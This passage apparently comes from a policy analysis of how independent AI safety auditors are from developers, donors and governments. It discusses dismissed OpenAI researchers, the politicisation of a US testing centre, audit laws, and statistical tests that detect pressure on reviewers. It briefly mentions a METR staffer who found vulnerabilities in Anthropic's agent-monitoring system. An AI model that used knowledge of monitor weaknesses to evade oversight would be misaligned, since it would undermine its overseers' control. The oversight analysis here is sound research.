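With Apollo's pilot running for four months and Transluce's staff not due to start until December, the disputed terms so far only give OpenAI opportunities for influence. The reports may show whether it used them. A list of refused requests would be useful evidence, but a report with no refusals could mean either that OpenAI was generous or that the assessors had learned not to ask.

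### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Auditors also depend on people inside a company who know where to look. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers because they had allegedly passed confidential material to an AI safety group outside the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals may have made insiders who could help auditors more cautious.

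The three fired researchers published an open letter a week later denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They said the company's statements about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI. They addressed the letter to several oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full report. They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

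OpenAI said that it dismissed the three after an investigation and that they had committed a "significant breach of trust". It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company responded to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covers the company's response to the claim that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns.

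NPR reports that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Sharing information with evaluators was therefore part of his job. The dispute seems to be about whether the three had permission to share particular information, which outsiders can't judge without seeing the information and the rules. A developer is entitled to enforce confidentiality, and few developers would let auditors in if employees could disclose whatever they liked.

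Even if OpenAI dismissed the three for good reason, employees who believe a frank conversation could get them fired may tell auditors less. An auditor could then judge honestly and still reach a milder verdict because it had less evidence. Since the evidence itself would have changed, this would not be a shift as defined earlier.

So far, the evidence for this chilling effect is the dismissed researchers' own account. They know their former colleagues well, but they have an obvious interest in the claim. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and so also has an interest in the subject, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals show the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. Korbak later criticised the embedded pilots and called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". He knows first-hand how OpenAI worked with evaluators but also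 has a grievance against it, so his specific claims about access are worth checking, and his view of the company's motives should be treated with some caution.

### Political control of the US testing centre

A government evaluator depends on politicians rather than on a developer's money. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ran additional tests before the Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 Sol, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

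An earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), described a more formal change. Citing The Information, it said the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier, which would have been around April, to co-manage the centre.

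That date matters for Sol because the June request to hold back the model reportedly came from concerns at the same two White House offices. If Kratsios and Cairncross had accepted Lutnick's invitation by then, people on the side that wanted the model held back were helping to run the evaluator whose tests would inform the release decision. That would have given them an opportunity for influence, but nothing in these reports shows that either office changed a test or a result.

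By November, critics were worried about pressure in the other direction, fearing that the White House might politicise decisions and that the centre would alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A White House official also mentioned coordination problems when discussing the plan with The Information.

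The case for closer coordination is reasonable, since evaluators of dangerous hacking abilities may need information from security agencies, and elected officials should decide how much risk to accept. But officials can decide what to do about a model's hacking ability without controlling the people who measure it. Because such a small centre can test only a few systems thoroughly, someone who sets its priorities could also influence its findings without editing a report.

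The centre's leaders have had little job security. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also been acting director since then. The finding that judges stopped giving longer sentences near elections once they were about to retire is moderate evidence that job security reduces pressure, but it does not show how large the effect would be for an official whose superiors can replace him at any time.

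The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. National security could justify withholding some results, but without the reports, researchers can't check whether the centre's verdicts became milder or stricter after the White House became more involved.

Political pressure is also harder to correct for than pressure from a developer. A developer nearly always wants a pass, so a reader can be more sceptical of a favourable finding from an auditor who depends on the developer. An administration may want one model delayed for security reasons and another approved quickly to help American companies. A reader who doesn't know what officials wanted in a given case can't tell whether to be more sceptical of a favourable finding or an unfavourable one.

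### Charges of capture

Some critics think developers have captured auditors, meaning that auditors have come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. Their best evidence is METR's account of the claims it left out, because it documents an effect of influence. The friendships between METR's staff and AI company employees, which Gyges holds against METR, and the job talks that Bak-Coleman describes show only an opportunity for influence. A friendship can make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass someone, but it can also bring candid information that a stranger would not get.

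Goodfire presents a more unusual conflict. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good independently. Mowshowitz cites this in discussing Goodfire's motives. Turning down that much money shows some independence, but a company that has received one offer may reasonably hope for another, and an unflattering public report could make one less likely. We can't tell from either point what Goodfire will publish.

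METR's record with Anthropic in 2026 is the strongest reply to the charge of capture. METR told the public that one of the company's risk reports was inadequate and, six months later, that another had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. A fully captured auditor would hardly have done that. This record doesn't rule out the narrower charge that an auditor may be frank about its main conclusions and still give way on redactions, comparisons and tone, which is roughly what METR has described.

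### Charges of ideological bias

Other critics think auditors exaggerate danger. The organisations attract people who already believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some of their donors believe it too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that considers AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems, helped fund Apollo's launch in 2023. If Apollo found little to worry about, such donors might reasonably move their money elsewhere.

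This worry has also affected the US testing centre. In 2024, VentureBeat reported that staff at its parent institute opposed the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to help lead the centre's predecessor. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe, would compromise the institute's objectivity, but the government appointed him anyway. Christiano had founded the research organisation from which METR grew and had also worked at OpenAI, so a critic could have accused him of leaning toward either side.

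These facts show shared beliefs and an opportunity for donors to influence auditors, but they don't show that a donor or a belief distorted any finding. METR has also published results that don't fit a simple preference for alarm. In a randomised trial in 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced software developers 19% slower on their own projects, although the developers had expected to work faster. It later judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

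A mixed record of verdicts is only a partial defence against charges of bias. Someone would also need to check the evidence behind each verdict, which is possible for the published trial but not for most of the redacted material about Anthropic.

An auditor's beliefs can also bias a verdict without any outside pressure. An auditor who has always expected catastrophe may judge ambiguous evidence harshly even if nobody is watching or paying. That bias is already present in *v*(*e*, 0), the verdict without pressure, so protecting the auditor from donors would not remove it, though adding a second auditor with different expectations might. If the same auditor became harsher because a donor was about to renew a grant, the change would be a shift caused by pressure, and more secure funding could help.

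Social ties make the two sides hard to separate. Many employees of AI companies worry about AI, so an auditor's friends at a developer may want the auditor to sound alarmed about the technology but treat their employer kindly. Donors can have mixed interests too. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic.

The charges of capture and ideological bias can therefore both be true of the same auditor. It could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while being too gentle about how a particular company handles them. A developer that presents itself as the responsible builder of a dangerous technology might be comfortable with that combination. METR's decision not to compare companies would fit this pattern, but its criticism of Anthropic does not.

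## Which protections do AI auditing rules contain, and how well are they supported?

Most enacted and proposed rules for auditing AI developers leave the developer to choose and pay its auditor. In Gujarat, changing that arrangement and adding back-checks cut false passes by about 80%. The AI rules differ mainly in whom they cover, what the auditor may see and who publishes the result.

### What governments have asked for

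President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

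The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January. The companies will therefore pick their auditors before the standards are due, and an auditor hired in December could help its client decide what counts as good enough.

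Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. From 2028, the largest developers must hire a third party every year to check their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) gives the threshold for this requirement as $500 million in annual revenue.

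According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor may have no financial tie to the developer except the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But the developer can still consider the result when deciding whether to rehire the auditor. If an audit costs $2 million a year and a critical report raises the auditor's chance of losing next year's contract from 10% to 40%, the report costs the auditor an expected $600,000, even though this year's fee is unchanged.

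The audit also tests the developer partly against its own promises. According to DLA Piper (2026), it covers compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so a developer could make the audit easier to pass by promising less. The developer then publishes a "high-level summary" of the report within 30 days, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Even if the auditor resisted all pressure, the developer could soften its criticism in that summary.

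| Rule | Status | Who must have an audit | Who chooses the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | Six companies that promised one | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | The largest frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | The largest frontier developers, every six months | The developer, from licensed organisations |
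| EU Code of Practice | Binding on developers that sign it | Signatories | The signatory |

California certifies AI evaluators but does not require anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, a state agency can designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods as independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues list both as enacted in September 2026. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that SB 813 failed, but it describes a version in which the attorney general would accredit the organisations. Developers who met the organisations' standards would gain protection from lawsuits. The enacted law uses a different agency, so the essay may describe an earlier draft.

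Designation should keep out incompetent evaluators, but it may do little to make evaluators independent. If evaluations are voluntary, a strict evaluator can hold a state certificate and still have no clients. Connecticut's pilot scheme gives verified companies supporting evidence to use in civil cases, so developers have more reason to press evaluators for a pass.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would use evaluators licensed through the federal Commerce Department. A licence somewhat strengthens an evaluator's position against its client, but officials could take it away if they dislike a verdict.

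The EU AI Act's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The Code describes appropriate access for these evaluators only in general terms. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on how to define their qualifications and independence, and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

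### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators have written more detailed rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Anyone who owns shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family member does, should recuse themselves. The standard also covers working conditions. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power and time to explore, and freedom to choose their methods and how to present the results.

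Bak-Coleman found that the AEF-1 checklist does not cover pending job offers, recent jobs or past consulting, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months. One person credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not show this.

The gap on competitors matters more when the pressure is for a fail verdict. AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a rival, which may gain from an unfavourable verdict. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. Under the stricter rule that American heart specialists use for their treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing product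 may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access to pressure evaluators, and that it doesn't require an evaluator's donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. If these gaps were closed, readers would learn about more connections, but they would still have to guess how far to discount the verdict.

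*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026, calls for more protections, including full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with AI developers. Accenture helps to sell Claude, so its arrangement with Anthropic seems to fail the last of these conditions. The letter allows only temporary redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. It also asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

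More than 100 people signed the letter. Some of them run evaluation organisations that would get more work if developers accepted it, so their support is weak evidence that the conditions are sufficient. But several conditions would make these organisations' own work easier for others to check.

The letter's request for several evaluators with different views is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose each of three auditors misses a particular flaw 20% of the time. All three will miss it only 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many of the Forum's members share board members and funders. Kalkar and colleagues quote a similar warning about an ideological "monoculture" from the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party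 AI Assessment Right* (2026). A second auditor would probably help most if it had different funders and expected different results.

### A fund that assigns the auditor

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. Developers would have to pay fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. This right to object is much narrower than the right to strike names that helped American brokerage firms get friendlier arbitrators.

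The payment rules guard against pressure in both directions. An evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The fund would pay in stages, provided the evaluator followed a plan recorded before testing and justified any changes. This would make it harder to pick a scoring rule after seeing the results. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding records.

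The fund would reserve money for repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block. The body that licenses evaluators would review some jobs chosen at random, along with high-stakes jobs and those that drew credible complaints. These reviews would be a form of back-check, though reviewing an evaluator's paperwork is weaker than making an independent second measurement.

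Unlike the Gujarat trial, the proposal would not assign evaluators at random. A committee would choose them by expertise, capacity and past quality, and use rotation or competitive bidding when several qualified. That is reasonable when few organisations can do the work, but it also moves the pressure to the committee, since developers and campaign groups would both have reason to lobby the people who set its criteria. As a compromise, the committee could decide who is qualified and then choose among them by lottery.

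Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions do not exist, and they report no measured effects for their protections in AI. Some of the group also belong to organisations that evaluate AI and might gain from a guaranteed market.

A fund that companies can leave would be weaker. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pool their money and that the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, provide the first capital. Evaluators would then not depend on a single client, but the industry as a whole would still have influence over the budget. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has a similar problem. Meta cannot take back the initial $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board depends on Meta to refill the trust.

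The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one body to accredit and fund evaluators. That would be simpler, but an evaluator that offended that body could lose its licence and its income together. Kalkar and colleagues would place the fund under the licensing body but give it separate governance, which reduces that risk without removing it.

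### Better access and graded assurance

Other proposals focus on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors use more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so the paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

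The levels would make it harder to present a brief test as a thorough audit. But they mostly describe the evidence, and an auditor who sees all of it can still be lenient. To address leniency, the paper separately recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and the industry. It also calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for a body to audit the auditors.

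Labels can also create pressure. If customers or insurers required level 2, developers would want auditors to describe borderline audits as level 2, much as Gujarat's plants wanted readings just inside the legal limit. Someone other than the auditor would need to check the level claimed.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out terms for auditors who work inside a developer. They should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and the developer should give a specific reason for refusing any request. Auditors should work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the auditor would state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the system matures, to a government body if the board did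 not act.

Early assessments suggest that access matters. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had six days on site and could not query the model involved. These cases show that auditors with inside access can find things that outside tests would miss, which improves accuracy. Neither case measured whether the auditors' judgement shifted.

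Continuous work may also weaken independence, since auditors who spend a year in a developer's office are with their host much longer than a referee is with a home club. Rotating some of the staff and keeping others who know the systems might reduce that risk. The paper's terms would do more to protect an auditor's report from the developer than to keep familiarity from affecting the auditor's judgement.

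### Insurers in place of hired auditors

An essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI opposes a system in which developers select and pay competing verifiers, and proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay the claims, while an auditor that wrongly passes a dangerous model may lose some reputation.

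An insurer also has a reason not to be too strict. If it charges too much or refuses to cover a safe model, it loses the premium to a competitor. In principle, insurance therefore discourages both overestimating and underestimating risk, which few of the other proposals do.

The incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what the insurer must pay. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $50 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's share of that expected loss is only $1 million, so it has little financial reason to investigate the risk of damage above that limit. Insurers also have few past claims to help them estimate the risk of a rare disaster, and they do not have to pay for harm that nobody can successfully sue over.

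Insurers can also face competitive pressure, because developers will look for the lowest premium. An insurer might accept a flattering safety report to win business this year and face the claims later. Insurance therefore changes the incentive to be lenient more than it removes it, and someone would still need to test the models. It looks most promising for frequent, limited harms such as faulty advice or data leaks, where claims would soon show which insurers had judged badly. This argument is based on incentives, and no measured effect in AI supports it.

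### How the protections compare

The table below compares nine protections. Its last column assumes that the protection works as intended.

| Protection | Evidence from other fields | Presence in AI rules | Which side it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Part of the Gujarat reform; in Philadelphia's courts, it did not stop sentences rising before elections | Absent from the rules above | Both, but only when someone chooses the auditor |
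| Pooled payment | Part of the Gujarat reform; investor-paid credit ratings were not clearly better | Proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | Mainly the pass side; also donors if it replaces their money |
| Back-checks | Part of the Gujarat reform, with tentative separate evidence; encouraging observational evidence from financial audits | Repeat tests and quality reviews proposed for the pooled fund | Both |
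| Accuracy scoring | A bonus in Gujarat probably made auditors more candid; evidence from baseball is disputed | Hidden proficiency tests proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | Both, if errors in each direction count equally |
| Tenure | Judges about to retire stopped giving longer sentences before elections; judges with life tenure still responded to hopes of promotion | The Forum asks for funding that survives unflattering findings | Both, unless the auditor wants another job |
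| Disclosure | Publicity seems to have ended a racial bias among basketball referees; hiding skating judges' names did not reduce favouritism | AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts | Both, if donors and rivals count as well as the developer |
| Rotation | Judges were not harsher before elections when working away from their voters; results for financial auditors are mixed | Proposed as one way to share out work from the pooled fund | Both, where the pressure is local |
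| Editorial control | Part of the Health Effects Institute's design, with no measured effect | In the Forum's letter and, with limits, OpenAI's pilots | Mainly the pass side |
| Several auditors at once | A second rating agency was followed by more responsive ratings; in ski jumping, other judges offset favouritism | In the Forum's letter; OpenAI has engaged four organisations | Both, if the auditors have different interests |

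The strongest evidence supports Gujarat's combination of random auditor assignment, pooled payment and back-checks, but AI laws mostly lack these measures. Illinois's SB 315 relies instead on rules about auditors' competence and financial ties. Gujarat's old system also had strict rules for auditors, yet false passes were widespread. This is a moderately strong reason to doubt that the Illinois rules will be enough when an audit depends on measurable facts.

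Little measured evidence supports giving auditors editorial control over their reports, but this protection is still worth keeping. If a developer can delete a finding, protecting the auditor's judgement won't bring that finding to the public. Random assignment serves a different purpose because it affects what auditors are willing to write in the first place.

### Measuring a shift with seeded cases

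The most direct way to test these protections in AI evaluation itself would be to place seeded cases, which have known right answers, among real ones without telling the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues recommend hidden tests of this kind, based on practice in forensic laboratories, to check whether evaluators perform as well in ordinary work as they do when they know they are being tested.

To measure the effect of pressure, a company could randomly divide its reviewers into two groups and give both the same test answers, some harmful and some harmless. One group would work as usual, while the other would also see a message from a manager who wanted the product approved by Friday. A third group could see a message about a recent scandal, to test the effect of pressure to fail the product. Reviewers should know that their work may include test cases, but not which cases they are.

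Missed flaws alone do not show that pressure made reviewers lenient, because tired reviewers miss flaws too. The harmless cases help to separate the two. A lenient reviewer flags fewer answers of both kinds, while a careless one tends to miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. Psychologists measure the difference with

ability = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *H* is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer flags, *F* is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher threshold means that the reviewer demands more evidence before flagging an answer. The figures below are invented.

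| Reviewers | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Ability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| Lenient under pressure | 65% | 8% | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| Careless under pressure | 65% | 25% | 1.06 | 0.14 |

Both groups under pressure miss 35% of the harmful cases, up from 20%. The lenient reviewers can still tell good answers from bad but have raised their threshold for flagging an answer. The careless reviewers have kept nearly the same threshold but lost much of their ability to tell good answers from bad. Protection from the manager might help the lenient reviewers most, and more time might help the careless ones.

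### How many cases would a test need?

Suppose a company wants to detect that rise in missed flaws, from 20% to 35%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when pressure has no effect (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). The number of seeded flaws that each group needs is approximately

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

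where *p*₁ is 0.20, *p*₂ is 0.35 and *p̄* is their average, 0.275. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The first term in the square brackets is about 1.24 and the second about 0.52. Their sum squared is 3.10, and dividing by 0.15² gives 138 seeded flaws per group, or 276 in all.

This formula assumes that judgements are independent, but one reviewer's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer sees *m* seeded flaws and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the company should multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 flaws per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95 and each group needs about 270 judgements, so 14 reviewers per group would be enough.

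That is feasible for output review. If each reviewer judges 200 answers a day and 2% of those answers contain seeded flaws, the test takes one working week. Harmless seeded cases add to the workload, but reviewers can judge them in the same week.

The same test is much harder to run on third-party audits. If auditors examine six developers a year and a tester plants five flaws in each audit, collecting even the smaller sample of 276 flaws would take more than nine years. A single year's 30 flaws would give only 15 per group. With that few, the test could reliably detect a rise from 20% only if the new rate reached about 70%, and it would probably miss a real shift of 15 points.

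Planting the flaws is also difficult because the tester would usually need the developer's help, whether to train a version of a model to misbehave or to remove entries from a copy of its monitoring logs. The developer would then know which flaws the auditor was supposed to find, so an outside body would have to keep that information from the auditor and from the developer's staff who deal with the auditor. Such secrecy can fail, as it did when KPMG used leaked lists of the audits due for inspection.

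AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, has run a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to three Google DeepMind researchers whom MINT Research quotes. This arrangement stops a developer from preparing its model for a particular test. It doesn't protect the evaluator from pressure, but a similar system could help hide seeded cases.

### Duplicates, thresholds and sealed drafts

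Blind duplicates don't require a known right answer. A tester gives the same case to two reviewers, or to one reviewer twice with a long gap in between, and changes only who seems to want the verdict. The experiment on forensic experts hired by opposing sides used the same idea.

Suppose reviewers judge 200 cases twice, once without pressure and once after a message from the developer. Thirty verdicts change from fail to pass and 12 from pass to fail. If the message had no effect, the 42 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than 1% of the time. The message therefore probably caused a net shift of nine percentage points toward passing. The tester should vary which version comes first, so that the effect of practice isn't mistaken for the effect of pressure.

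Duplicates cannot show which verdict was right. Without a neutral version of the case, they also cannot show whether the developer's message made reviewers lenient or a critic's message made them harsh. For audits, two teams could assess the same file of evidence, with only one in contact with the developer. This would cost nearly twice as much, but it would need no planted flaws, and each audit would produce many smaller judgements to compare.

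Auditors can use existing records to check for bunching, an excess of scores just to one side of the pass mark. If reviewers score answers from 0 to 100 and pass those at 50 or above, about as many scores should fall just below 50 as just above it. If 10 answers scored from 45 to 49 and 30 scored from 50 to 54, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2 times in 1,000. That excess just above the pass mark suggests pressure to pass answers, while an excess just below it would suggest pressure to fail them.

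Scores can bunch just on the passing side of a threshold for innocent reasons, such as developers improving a system only until it passes. Ruling these out would require back-checks of AI evaluators' work, as in Gujarat. Opposing pressures could also push similar numbers of scores across the threshold in each direction, leaving no bunching. Checking for bunching is currently of little use for frontier models because there are few of them and many verdicts about them are written judgements rather than scores.

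An easier test for audits would be to have the auditor send its first draft and supporting evidence to an outside body before the developer, a donor or an official sees anything. The body would keep a dated copy, and could later compare it with the published report and ask what new evidence justified each change. METR has already published an original and an updated review of one Anthropic report side by side, so the idea is practical. If every audit did this, researchers could count how often conclusions became milder or harsher without new evidence, though they would not detect pressure that softened the first draft.
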